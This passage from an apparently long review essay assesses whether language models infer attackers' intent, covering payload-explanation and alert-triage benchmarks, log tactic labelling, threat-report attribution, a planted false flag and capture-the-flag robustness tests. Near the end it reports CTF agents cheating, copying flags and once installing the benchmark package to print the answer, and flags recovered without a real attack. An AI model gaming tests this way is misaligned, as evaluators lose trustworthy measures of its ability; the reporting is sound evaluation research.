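Research on vulnerable source code gives another reason for caution, although the models there explain a flaw in a program, not anyone's intention. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 30.3% of correct verdicts came with invented or causally wrong reasoning, and *DREA* (2026) puts the share at 26% to 55%. Model judges can miss such errors. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) had models record each step of their analysis in a fixed format that a program could check against the code. A model judge that read ordinary prose explanations found nothing wrong in 86.8% of the cases where this check found an error. The check also counts omitted steps as errors, which makes it stricter than most readers. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026)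 reports far better results, with human graders giving full marks to 93.6% of one model's explanations.

Sun and colleagues say they use the judge's scores only to compare models, but the judge is bad at ranking them. The experts' marks do support the general claim that the explanations were good, and the two experts gave identical marks for accuracy 98.4% of the time. It is reasonable to accept that these models can usually explain what a web payload targets and how it works, and to ignore the benchmark's ranking.

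### Disguised payloads

Attackers often *obfuscate* a payload, changing how it looks but not what it does. In the search-box example, `UNION/**/SELECT` has an empty comment in place of the space. The database interprets it the same way, but a filter that searches for `UNION SELECT` will miss it. The 100 pairs of plain and disguised payloads therefore provide evidence about the third requirement for a representation, that it persist when the surface form changes.

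Disguising the payloads did little harm to the explanations. Intent scores for DeepSeek and Qwen did not change significantly, and those for GLM and Kimi fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points. Type accuracy was higher on the disguised payloads (0.967 to 0.978) than on the rest (0.907 to 0.929). Sun and colleagues suggest that the disguises made the type of attack more obvious. A simpler explanation is that "the rest" includes all 40 benign requests, and mistaking benign requests for attacks was one of DeepSeek's two main kinds of error.

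The models were worse at analysing the disguise itself. Each recognised 91 of 92 disguised payloads, but they also labelled 59% to 64% of the plain attack payloads as disguised. A verdict of "disguised" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. The models fully identified the disguise technique in 49% to 59% of cases. A model can get the payload's purpose right without working out how the text was altered, perhaps because enough recognisable fragments survive.

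Some of the variants may also not do what the originals did. Sun and colleagues confirmed that 80 of the 100 were equivalent. Variants written by language models often have this problem. Gabbireddy (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection*, ran such variants of cross-site scripting payloads in a browser and found that only 15% behaved like the original, or 22% after extra training. If a model explains a variant that no longer works as if it did, the model has recognised the original rather than analysed the variant.

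The disguise is also evidence about the sender. A shopper has no reason to put an empty comment between two database keywords, so the disguised version should make an observer more confident that somebody is attacking or testing the site, even though the immediate goal is the same. None of the four tasks requires that judgement.

Because the plain payloads came from public collections, the models had probably seen many of them in training, along with explanations. A second set of tests partly addresses this concern. To see whether their results would generalise, Sun and colleagues tested the models on 180 new records, none of which shared a payload with the main set. These were 100 attack payloads from the alerts of working web firewalls, 50 variants and 30 benign requests from web crawlers. Type accuracy was 0.939 to 0.967 and intent scores were 4.07 to 4.38, so the main result does not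 depend on one set of strings. The weakness on severity was less stable. GLM went from the fewest exact matches to the most (0.683), and its gap between intent and severity was no longer clearly different from zero. Firewall rules had already flagged the 100 new plain payloads as attacks, so these tests cannot show how the models would explain an attack that looks ordinary.

### Deciding whether a request is an attack

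In a second experiment, the models had to decide whether a request was an exploitable attack. The 249 requests included 117 attacks that worked and 75 benign requests. This time the prompt also gave the application, the address, the affected parameter and the type of attack, so the models' high scores for naming the type mean very little. Mentioning an attack may also have encouraged false alarms.

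| Detector | Working attacks caught (of 117) | Benign requests flagged (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 115 (0.983) | 30 (0.400) |
| ModSecurity with standard rules | 113 (0.966) | 15 (0.200) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 112 (0.957) | 23 (0.307) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 112 (0.957) | 21 (0.280) |
| Kimi K3 | 111 (0.949) | 23 (0.307) |
| Burp Suite | 104 (0.889) | 0 |
| ZAP | 90 (0.769) | 56 (0.747) |
| sqlmap | 17 (0.145) | 0 |

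Burp Suite and ZAP are general security scanners, and sqlmap scored low because it looks only for SQL injection. The most relevant comparison is ModSecurity, a firewall that matches requests against a published list of patterns. It caught one or two more attacks than three of the four models and flagged fewer benign requests than any of the four. Like the Splunk rule for the `net group` command, ModSecurity does not represent anyone's purpose, so a high detection rate on these requests is not evidence that the models do.

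The rules might do worse on other attacks. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), the same rule set at the same default strictness caught 87.9% of 901 SQL injection inputs generated by Burp Suite. The models might have an advantage on less familiar payloads, but this experiment does not test that.

The remaining 57 requests had the form of an attack but could not succeed in the application that received them. They are the most interesting cases because their appearance, effect and intention can differ. A reader that goes by appearance would call such a request exploitable, one that works out what it does would say it is not, and one interested in the actor would add that someone who sent it to a real site might well have intended an attack. ModSecurity raised an alert for 45 of the 57, as expected from pattern matching. Sun and colleagues leave these cases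 out of the detection rates and give no corresponding figures for the language models, so the results that could best have distinguished the models from the rules are unreported.

### Good explanations and wrong decisions

The four models made 18 misses between them, on eight attacks. Sun and colleagues gave the eight attacks to all four models again, this time with the prompt that asks for an explanation. For four of the attacks, every model named the right type and earned an intent score of at least 4.0, even though at least one model had earlier called the attack unexploitable. Sun and colleagues conclude that failures of understanding account for only 12.5% to 50% of the misses, and that understanding and detection are "partially decoupled".

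Those percentages are shaky because the calculation divides each model's failures by all eight attacks, including those the model had caught. GLM's 50% is four failures in eight reruns, but GLM had originally missed only two attacks. All four models labelled both path-traversal requests benign in the rerun, yet the judge's intent scores for them ranged from 1.0 to 5.0. Under the scoring guide, a traversal that reaches only harmless files may count as benign, so these cases may be borderline. If they aren't, the judge gave full marks to an explanation that mistook an attack for an ordinary request.

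The two prompts also contained different questions and different information. "This string tries to read the account table" and "it would not work at this address" can both be true. A model that gives the first answer and then wrongly gives the second may have understood the payload and made a mistake about the application.

Hu and colleagues provide better evidence of a separation between reasoning and verdict, because their models gave both in the same answer. Errors in the reasoning were about equally common whether the verdict was right or wrong. The models also tended to make the same errors on a flawed function and its repaired version, and in 32.3% of such pairs the errors matched at every stage of the audit. Hu and colleagues infer that the general look of the code causes many of the false alarms. The general look of a web request may also explain why the models flagged benign ones,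 but nobody has run the equivalent test on payloads.

Outside security, too, a model's ability to explain something can differ from its ability to act on it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply them. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this is to be expected because a model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. A person who explains a concept well can usually apply it too, but a language model may be able to explain a concept and not apply it, or apply it and not explain it.

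If a model explains the search-box payload correctly and then calls the request harmless, it may have lacked the relevant information when it made the decision, had the information but not used it, or used it but given more weight to something else, such as an address that looked safe. The model's answers would be the same in all three cases.

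## Inferring goals and motives from logs and threat reports

Unlike a payload, which is one action, a log records many actions, often by the same actor, so it can contain evidence of that actor's goal. If someone lists the network's administrators, resets one administrator's password and then logs in to the customer database, the last two steps help to explain the first, but they are weaker evidence of the motive.

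### Labelling the steps of an attack

In *LogPrécis*, Boffa, Drago and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to label each part of an attack with an ATT&CK tactic. The input is a Unix shell session, meaning every command between login and logout. In one example, an intruder turns off the firewall, downloads a file, makes it executable and runs it. The first step counts as Impact (interfering with the system), and the rest count as Execution (running malicious code).

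The same command can serve different tactics, depending on context. Deleting a file with `rm` counts as Persistence if the intruder is replacing the owner's login keys with their own, as Impact if the file holds firewall settings, and as Defence Evasion if it holds traces of the attack. A rule that matches `rm` can't distinguish these cases. According to Boffa and colleagues, neither can Word2Vec, an older method that represents each word the same way wherever it occurs.

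Their best version started from CodeBERT, a model that Microsoft had trained on computer code. They first continued its training on about 20,000 unlabelled shell scripts, both ordinary and malicious, to teach it, for example, that `cat` is a command. Then five experts labelled 360 attack sessions, and the researchers trained the model on 60% of them. Long sessions didn't fit into the model, so the researchers cut them into pieces and added the two neighbouring commands at each end. This overlap improved the model's labels, which suggests that it was using the surrounding commands.

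The model gave the right label 91.2% of the time on sessions held out for testing. More than half of the words in the labelled sessions belonged to a single tactic, Discovery, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve. By a stricter measure, the model got the whole sequence of tactics right in 66.9% of sessions.

Boffa and colleagues then ran LogPrécis on about 400,000 different sessions from *honeypots*, decoy machines set up to attract intruders. They treated each sequence of labels as a fingerprint of the attack and found fewer than 3,000 distinct fingerprints. This reduction is useful because an analyst can read 3,000 patterns but not 400,000 scripts. However, it doesn't test accuracy, because the model itself produced the labels on these sessions.

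The paper describes tactics as the "whys" of an attack, but they are only the immediate reasons for an intruder's actions. In the firewall example, the intruder's further goal depends on what the downloaded file does. It might mine cryptocurrency, send spam or spy on the machine's owner, and the session would look the same in each case. LogPrécis also never has to distinguish attacks from legitimate activity, because nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a honeypot. Its "harmless" label covers only trivial sessions, such as one that prints a word on the screen. It would probably label an administrator who deletes old log files as an intruder hiding their tracks.

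### From tactics to strategy and personality

Other researchers have tried to infer attackers' thinking from logs. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (Hans, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used data from Operation 418, an experiment in which security professionals spent two days attacking a simulated company network. Suricata, a network monitoring program, recorded the traffic. The traffic was encrypted, so the logs showed when machines connected, for how long and how much data they exchanged, but not what they sent.

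A language model read these logs one entry at a time while keeping a short summary of what the attacker seemed to be doing. It classified each new entry as continuing that action or starting another, which turned thousands of log entries into a list of actions. For each action, the model then looked up similar entries in the ATT&CK catalogue and chose the techniques that fitted, taking earlier actions into account.

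The attackers had also kept notes on their tools, actions and objectives as they worked. Such notes are very good evidence of intention because the attackers wrote them before they knew the outcome. But another language-model system, rather than a person, had derived the tactics from the notes, and Hans and colleagues measured how often the two systems agreed. Part of that agreement could come from tendencies that the two systems share.

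When the log-based system reported a tactic, the notes-based system usually reported it too, but the log-based system missed many tactics. It found more than 90% of those in early phases that are visible on the network, such as reconnaissance, and far fewer of those that happen inside a machine. Hans and colleagues attribute the gaps to the limits of network logs, which seems right. The log-based system also reported Collection (gathering data to steal) more often than the notes-based system did, which is harder to explain. Hans and colleagues suggest that attackers find collection too trivial to write down. The model may also have mistaken ordinary transfers for collection.

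The paper's larger claim concerns cognitive traits such as loss aversion, risk tolerance and persistence. Hans and colleagues conclude that a model can infer "cognitive signals" from network logs alone, but they report scores only for tactics. They don't compare any inferred trait with anything known about the person. An attacker who switches tools may dislike risk, or the first tool may have stopped working. To tell which, the researchers would need an independent measure of each participant's traits, or an experiment that varied what the participants stood to lose. They also can't use the data to test whether a model can infer motive, because all the participants had been asked to attack the network for the same study.

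### No attacks caught from a summary

An analyst who receives an alert usually wants to know first whether there is an attack. Sorting alerts this way is called *triage*. The tests below score how well a model judges the activity, not whether it identifies anyone's goal, but a model that misjudges the activity is unlikely to infer the goal correctly.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested four models on an invented alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and a summary of the network logs. The summary listed the number of events, the most common warnings and the busiest addresses. The real logs covered half an hour on a web server, during which an attacker scanned the site, tried many passwords and attempted to break in. For comparison, the researchers used logs from a quiet half-hour on the same server. They ran each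 model 100 times on each period.

None of the 400 runs on the attack period produced a verdict of "malicious". The researchers then let each model investigate in rounds of three calls. The first call selected searches from a short menu and could add one that wasn't on the menu, the second summarised the results, and the third returned either a verdict or a request for another round.

| Model | Attack period, summary only | Attack period, with searches | Quiet period, with searches |
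|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99 uncertain, 1 benign | 94 malicious, 6 uncertain | 89 benign, 10 uncertain, 1 malicious |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 benign | 81 malicious, 15 uncertain, 4 benign | 52 benign, 48 uncertain |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 uncertain | 100 malicious | 100 uncertain |
| Qwen3 30B | 65 uncertain, 35 benign | 95 malicious, 3 benign, 2 uncertain | 85 benign, 14 uncertain, 1 malicious |

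The paper's text describes the first result as all models wrongly calling the attack benign, but its figures show that three of the four mostly answered "uncertain". According to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, "A capable model handed unstructured context will guess." GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time rather than guessing, which is reasonable given a vague alert and a table of counts. Gemma, however, labeled everything benign whatever it was shown, often with no explanation.

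Missing evidence therefore explains most of this failure. In one run with searches, the model found 286 failed logins to a single account, which were missing from the summary because they were in a different log. The success with searches is limited evidence of the model's ability, because the instructions listed repeated login failures as something to look for and suggested "failure" as a search term. The 100 runs also all used the same attack, so the figures show how consistent each model was on this case but are little evidence of how it would do on others.

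The intention behind the failed logins is also uncertain. They came from 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. A forgotten script with an expired password could produce the same 286 lines. The verdict happened to be right, but a good analyst would want to rule out such a script first.

Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, asked models which machine was infected, who its user was, which web domains had delivered the infection and which outside servers the attacker was using to control it. Their system has a retrieval step that runs prepared searches and passes the most relevant results to the model. Without this step, the models named the infected machine correctly but missed every malicious domain and control server. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 found all the expected answers in four malware cases.

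However, the searches already contain much of the interpretation. The researchers developed them for the kinds of attack under test, checked them against known attack data and labelled each with an ATT&CK technique, such as "Service Stop" for the search that finds stopped services on industrial control machines. A model given these results has less to infer than one given a raw log. The questions are also about who, where and what, not about what the attacker wanted.

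### When the evidence was within reach

In the largest of these triage studies, models could search for evidence from the start and still missed many attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belong to an attack, built from four days of recorded activity on a simulated company network. The model starts with one alert, searches the surrounding logs freely, then dismisses the alert or passes it to a human analyst.

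The study compared five common ways of organising the model's work, all with GPT-4.1. The simplest ran up to three searches and then decided. Others searched step by step, took a majority vote over several investigations, or reviewed their own decision. The simplest did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2%.

Empty searches were one cause. When the step-by-step method found no records, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search had returned something. An empty search is evidence of innocence only to the extent that the same search would have found something during an attack. If the model searched for the wrong address or hour, an empty result is almost no evidence of innocence. None of the five methods checked whether the model had searched in the right places.

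But empty searches can't explain all the errors. The five methods together wrongly dismissed attack alerts 602 times, and in 391 of those cases (65%) at least one search had returned records, though some of those records may have been irrelevant. The reviews are clearer evidence of poor judgement. One method, Self-Refine, changed its answer 95 times on review, and 79 of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 74 of the 95 cases, it had found no new records since its first answer, so it reached a different answer from roughly the same evidence.

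Tsegai and colleagues then designed their own system, AIDA. One copy of the model investigates and commits to an answer, a second looks for flaws in that answer without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the earlier methods did. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attacks, but it sent more alerts to human analysts (18.4%, compared with 8.5% to 14.0%).

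In one case, seven successful logins to a mail account occurred within three minutes, and AIDA's first model attributed them to an attacker's script with 95% confidence. The second model generated the counterargument that all seven came from one address inside the company, no login had failed, and mail programs often reconnect like this. The third correctly dismissed the alert. An inference about an actor requires this kind of reasoning, which compares how well two explanations account for the same events.

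The debate's contribution is less clear. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first model alone had an F1 score of 0.917 and the full system had 0.952, a difference that could be due to chance. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged alerts that were real. Most of the improvement over the five earlier methods may come from how the first model searches and records its evidence.

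A more serious problem with the benchmark is that the detection rule behind an alert almost always reveals whether the alert is an attack. Each alert includes the number of the rule that produced it, and two rules about rejected web requests account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the 1,022 benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would catch 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.989. AIDA scored 0.958 on the same alerts. A system could therefore score very well by learning which rules tend to indicate attacks. AIDA's instructions were tuned on 170 other alerts from the same network, although the tuning wasn't meant to teach it the rules.

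AIDA also caught 95% of the attack alerts on a second simulated network with other kinds of attack. This makes it less likely that the result depends on two rule numbers, but that test had only about 20 attack alerts.

### Ordinary tools in the wrong hands

Intruders often use programs that are already on the victim's machines, such as the `net group` command, the Windows task scheduler, and PowerShell, which administrators use to automate their work. Security specialists call this *living off the land*. It leaves defenders few suspicious files to find, and they have to infer the actor's purpose almost entirely from context.

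A good test would show models the activity of both attackers and administrators. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuditBench, which comes close to this. Its 51 scenarios contain host logs, which are detailed records of the programs, files and connections on a machine. The researchers produced 25 scenarios in a laboratory, including five of ordinary activity such as system administration, software installation and web browsing. The other 26 come from OpTC, a large public collection of logs from the US defence research agency DARPA.

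Five models had to say whether each scenario contained an attack. They read the logs in pieces of 400 lines.

| Model | Laboratory attacks caught (of 5) | Ordinary laboratory pieces flagged (of 21) | OpTC attacks caught (of 5) | Ordinary OpTC pieces flagged (of 145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 0 | 5 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 18 | 5 | 115 |
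| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 18 | 5 | 116 |

The two Gemini models caught every attack, but they also flagged about four-fifths of the ordinary OpTC logs. An attack counts as caught if the model flags any piece of that scenario. Flagging 80% of all pieces at random would catch all five OpTC attacks about 99% of the time, so the Gemini models' perfect scores don't show that they can tell attacks from ordinary activity. GPT-5 and Llama 4 clearly distinguished the two, at least in the laboratory scenarios.

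The models had the relevant logs in this test, so missing evidence is less likely to explain their errors. Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models shared. In 18 of them, the models' written reasoning relied heavily on names. One machine ran a scheduled task called `clear_logs`, which started a file called `DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat`. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the task's name "the most damning evidence", although it could just as well belong to a routine clean-up job. An intruder might use such a name too, so it is some evidence, but the models gave too little weight to how many legitimate programs delete old logs. This is the same mistake as ignoring how rare intruders are when judging an ambiguous command.

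In 17 of the 19, the models also cited the order of events, such as which program had started which. They may have been following the sequence, or they may have been justifying a suspicion that the file name had already raised. Their written reasons aren't enough to tell which. Rerunning the test with renamed files would help, but the study doesn't report such a test.

Another of its results bears on whether the models' judgements are stable. For some scenarios, the researchers had the logs in two formats, the original text and a condensed version that lists which program acted on which file or connection. The models produced 75 false alarms on these scenarios, and only one of them occurred in both formats. A reader who had worked out what the actor was doing should make much the same mistakes in both. The comparison isn't perfect, because the condensed version leaves out some detail, but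 so little overlap suggests that the format strongly influenced what looked suspicious.

Four of the 19 false alarms may not have been model errors. They involved actions such as switching off system integrity checks or opening an outside connection from PowerShell. Anand and colleagues say that nobody could label these with certainty without knowing more about the organisation. The official label is "benign" because DARPA recorded no attack at that time, but a careful analyst might still have asked about them.

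*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on host logs and also found many false alarms in difficult data. The models had to pick out the programs, files and connections that belonged to an attack. On one pair of datasets from similar systems, precision (the share of flagged items that belonged to the attack) averaged 0.839 on the older, cleaner set and 0.237 on the newer, noisier one. On another pair it fell from 0.781 to 0.071. Two conventional detection programs also did much worse on the newer sets in earlier studies, so the decline isn't unique to language models. The researchers cut every stretch of log around a known attack, so the benchmark didn't test the models on periods without one.

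The HIDBench paper also argues that the models go beyond obvious signs. In an analysis of DeepSeek's reasoning on four attacks, most of the items the model listed were "inferred" from surrounding events rather than openly suspicious. But the examples of inferred items include `/etc`, `/var` and `/dev`, folders that exist on practically every Unix machine. Listing them shows that the model looked beyond the suspicious file, but not that it understood what the attacker was doing with that file.

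Context most clearly decides the label when the same log line appears in both an attack and ordinary activity, but such cases are rare. Tsegai and colleagues found only three attack alerts in their data whose log line, apart from the time and process number, also appeared in ordinary activity. AIDA dismissed all three, nearly half of its seven misses. Three cases are too few to support a conclusion, but they are the only ones in the benchmark where a model could not succeed by recognising the line.

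Combining logs can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Cadet and colleagues give the example of security certificates, which employees on many company networks routinely request. In one attack, an intruder requests a certificate under one name that lets them log in as someone else. The request and the approval each look normal on their own, but the mismatch between the names reveals the attack. Their system detected this pattern, though the searches for certificate requests and approvals had been prepared in advance.

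These logs often lack the fact that would settle what someone intended. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding job roles, approved maintenance and records of planned changes, but their models had none of this information. With such records, an experimenter could give a model the same `net group` session twice, once with an approved audit and once without. The departing employee would be hard to detect even with these records.

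### Intent in threat reports

Security companies publish reports on the attacks they investigate, and these reports discuss motive. SEvenLLM, a benchmark that Ji and colleagues published in 2024, uses such reports for 28 tasks in English and Chinese. In one task, attack-intent analysis, the model reads about an incident and explains what the attackers wanted.

The name of SEvenLLM's task is closer to the question of intention than that of any test on logs, but the model is given a report by a human analyst who has already studied the evidence, chosen what to mention and often stated a conclusion. If the analyst wrote that a group broke into a ministry "to gather intelligence", the model can answer by rewording that phrase. Hans and colleagues similarly note that human-written accounts express the attacker's reasoning in words, while machine logs contain no such cues. A high score on this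 task is evidence that a model can understand what an analyst wrote about intent. To test whether the model could have reached the conclusion itself, researchers would have to remove every interpretive sentence and leave only the events.

### Naming the attacker

Defenders also infer motive from *attribution*, which means working out which group carried out an attack. An attack by FIN7 is probably motivated by money, while one by Turla, a group known for spying on governments, is probably espionage. Once a model has named the group, it can supply the motive from general knowledge without inferring it from the events.

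A benchmark of attribution therefore has to hide the obvious clues. In the attribution task of CTIBench (Alam et al., 2024), the model reads a public report on an attack and has to name the group behind it. Alam and colleagues replaced the names of the group, its campaigns and its malware with a placeholder. Without this step the task would be close to trivial, because many malware families belong to a single group, and a model could identify that group from the malware's name.

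Even with the names removed, a report can contain details that identify the incident, such as an unusual tool, a particular victim or a distinctive date. The original report, names included, is on the internet, and a model trained on it may match these details to the incident and output the name of whoever was blamed. That would help an analyst with an old case, but not with an attack that nobody has written about. Incidents from after the model's training would make a fairer test.

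A correct answer is also limited evidence about intention, because groups change their plans, sell access to one another and sometimes work for more than one client. FIN7's usual motive is a good prior for an attack by FIN7, but the events of the particular attack should be able to change it.

### A false trail at the Olympics

Another weakness of attribution by resemblance is that attackers can read the same reports as defenders. On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the organisers' computers during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer and began comparing it with earlier attacks.

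One component seemed to point to Lazarus, a hacking group that many governments link to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools add a small block of data, the *Rich header*, to the programs they build. It records which versions of the tools were used, so it reflects a particular developer's set-up. The component's Rich header was identical to one in a data-wiping program that researchers had already connected with Lazarus.

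Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then checked the header against the rest of the program. The header listed tools from the late 1990s, but the code referred to a software library that didn't yet exist when those tools came out, so the program could not have been built the way the header indicated. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program, most likely so that investigators would find it.

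In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence with a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. Russia's athletes had been barred from competing under their own flag because of a doping scandal, and prosecutors presented the attack as retaliation. Investigators who followed the false trail would have inferred the wrong motive as well as the wrong country.

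An exact match with a known group is much weaker evidence if someone else could have planted it, like the audit ticket that an intruder could have filed. Kaspersky's researchers discovered the forgery by checking whether the clue was consistent with everything else they knew about the program. A model that relies on resemblance to published reports would probably stop at the match.

Asking a model about Olympic Destroyer today wouldn't show whether it can detect a false flag, because many articles explaining the solution were probably in its training data. A useful test would use new evidence with a planted clue and vary whether the clue is consistent with the rest of the program. The log studies don't include such a test. Anand and colleagues state that AuditBench leaves out attacks designed to evade language models, and Eilertsen and colleagues list manipulation of the model as an open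 problem. The false alarms in AuditBench suggest that planted clues could mislead some models. If a task named `clear_logs` can make routine maintenance look like an attack, an intruder might partly disguise a theft by naming the task `nightly_backup`.

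## Solving security puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a designer plants a weakness in a program or computer system, and the solver exploits it to recover a secret string called the flag. CTFs are popular for testing language models because they are simple to score, since the flag is either right or wrong. The models usually work as *agents*, meaning they can run commands, write programs and look at the results before deciding what to do next.

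### A cipher, step by step

Dynastic is an easy challenge from a 2024 competition. The solver gets an encrypted message and the short Python program that encrypted it. The write-up *Dynastic* retells the challenge's story, in which the player is handcuffed in a sealed chamber that will soon fill with hydrogen cyanide and needs the message to escape.

The program goes through the original message one character at a time, counting positions from 0. It converts each letter to a number from 0 (A) to 25 (Z), adds the letter's position, and converts the result back to a letter, starting again at A after Z. It leaves underscores and punctuation alone, but they still take up a position. If *p* is the number of the original letter at position *i* and *c* is the number of the encrypted one, then

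*c* = (*p* + *i*) mod 26, and therefore *p* = (*c* − *i*) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. The solver has to see that the second equation follows from the first and apply it to every letter. The encrypted message starts with `DJF_CTA`.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | D | J | F | _ | C | T | A |
| Move back by | 0 | 1 | 2 | | 4 | 5 | 6 |
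| Original | D | I | D | _ | Y | O | U |

The full message is a question about whether the reader knew of the Trithemius cipher, the method used here, and the solver submits that message as the flag. A solver who doesn't count the underscore as a position will get `ZPV` instead of `YOU`, so the puzzle requires some attention to what the program does.

It does not require any idea of why someone encrypted the message. A murderer, a spy or a schoolteacher could have used the same program, and the flag would be the same. In the notation used earlier for inferring goals,

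*P*(flag | program, message, motive) = *P*(flag | program, message).

A model that solves Dynastic by working through the program has understood what the program does, but its success is no evidence about whether it can infer a motive.

### Twenty-four versions of each puzzle

A model might also solve Dynastic because the code looks familiar. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock et al., 2026) tests for this with Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites a Python puzzle without changing what the program does, much as attackers disguise a payload. The paper uses 16 puzzles from two public collections, Cybench and InterCode. Three require decryption, ten require the solver to change the program or extract something from it, for example by removing a password check, and three only require running the program.

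| Version | What changes | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 98.0% |
| Renaming | Variables, functions and classes get new names, made of programming words or random text in several languages | 97.3% |
| Added comments | General remarks about programming, or nonsense in several languages | 97.0% |
| Added conditionals | `if` blocks that never run, or error-handling code around existing lines | 95.1% |
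| Added functions | Functions with no effect, some with names similar to those nearby | 94.3% |
| Added loops | Nested loops that never run, some of which reuse the puzzle's own variable names | 88.5% |
| Combined insertions | A limited number of all four additions | 64.0% |
| Renaming and combined insertions | Both of the above | 55.7% |
| Heavy obfuscation | A separate tool, PyObfuscator, renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the code | 28.4% |

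Inserted code has six options (none, the four single kinds, and the combination). Each can come with or without renaming and with or without heavy obfuscation, which makes 24 versions of each puzzle. The tool ran a known solution on every version to confirm that it was still solvable. Honarvar and colleagues tested 13 configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, running each configuration five times on every version. This produced 24,960 runs, and each percentage in the table is based on 1,040 of them.

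The models were almost certain to score high on the originals, because the researchers had chosen puzzles that earlier models could reliably solve. The three run-only puzzles also stayed easy under every disguise, which raises all the averages. If the models solved those three every time, they solved the other 13 about 56% of the time with combined insertions and only about 12% of the time under heavy obfuscation.

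Renaming alone made almost no difference, which is good evidence that solving these puzzles doesn't depend on names like `encrypt`, at least in short programs. Names seem to matter more when other code has been inserted. Renaming lowered the score by 7.3 points in the versions with added loops and by 8.3 points in those with combined insertions. The second difference is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, but renaming lowered the score for all five kinds of insertion. Perhaps names help a solver find the few relevant lines.

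The models often found those lines by searching. They made 4,440 tool calls on the original puzzles and 8,776 on the versions with combined insertions, where they heavily used `grep`, a program that finds lines containing given text. In one renamed puzzle with combined insertions, DeepSeek V3.2 searched for `bytes_to_long`, the name of a function that often appears in encryption code, then read the lines around it. The model used a surface pattern to find the code, but it still had to work out what the code did. Both kinds of processing can contribute to one correct answer, as we would expect from Beckmann and Queloz's hierarchy of mechanisms.

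Almost all the failed runs (97.9%) ended because the model had used up its 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% because it had submitted three wrong flags. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the disguises usually made the models work harder rather than reason wrongly. In one transcript that fits this account, DeepSeek recognised that the code was compressed, but a mistake in its decompression script used so many tokens that it ran out before it could finish. However, flags usually have a recognisable form, so a model that has misunderstood the puzzle can often tell that it hasn't found the flag and will keep trying. The small number of wrong submissions therefore doesn't show that the models rarely misunderstood the puzzles. Telling the models to reason more made little difference. It helped GPT-5.1 somewhat, slightly hurt Gemini and Qwen, and hardly affected Kimi K2.

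These results are relevant to the requirement that a representation hold across changes in wording, but the models here represented the meaning of a program. The 24 versions of Dynastic don't differ in anyone's goal or motive. Studying intention would require minimal pairs that keep the code the same and change the purpose of the person running it.

### Remembered solutions

Solutions to Dynastic are on the internet, and rewriting the program doesn't change the flag, so a model that had memorised the flag could have submitted it for any of the 24 versions. This probably didn't happen often, because scores fell steeply when the code was compressed, and compression would not make a memorised flag harder to recall. But a model may have remembered the method, which would help once it had recovered readable code.

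One way to avoid the problem is to use puzzles from competitions that are still running. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found that agents solved 14.4% of the puzzles in an older public benchmark but only 6.3% in five live competitions. The models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are now old, and the live puzzles may simply have been harder. The researchers also told two of the models to ignore anything they already knew about the puzzle, and the number solved on the public benchmark fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. That drop could be due to chance. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, and there is no way to check whether they obeyed it.

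The evidence that agents look up answers is much clearer. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent a web search tool, its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying a flag. In one case the agent installed the benchmark's software package and printed the answer.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026) examined individual solutions by newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Its system finds where the flag first appeared in the record of a run, and language models then judge whether the agent had carried out a real attack before that point. Of 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% followed a real attack. Another 10.9% came from reasoning that human reviewers accepted, as when a model works out a cipher without running any code. The remaining 16.2% had neither a real attack nor accepted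 reasoning behind them.

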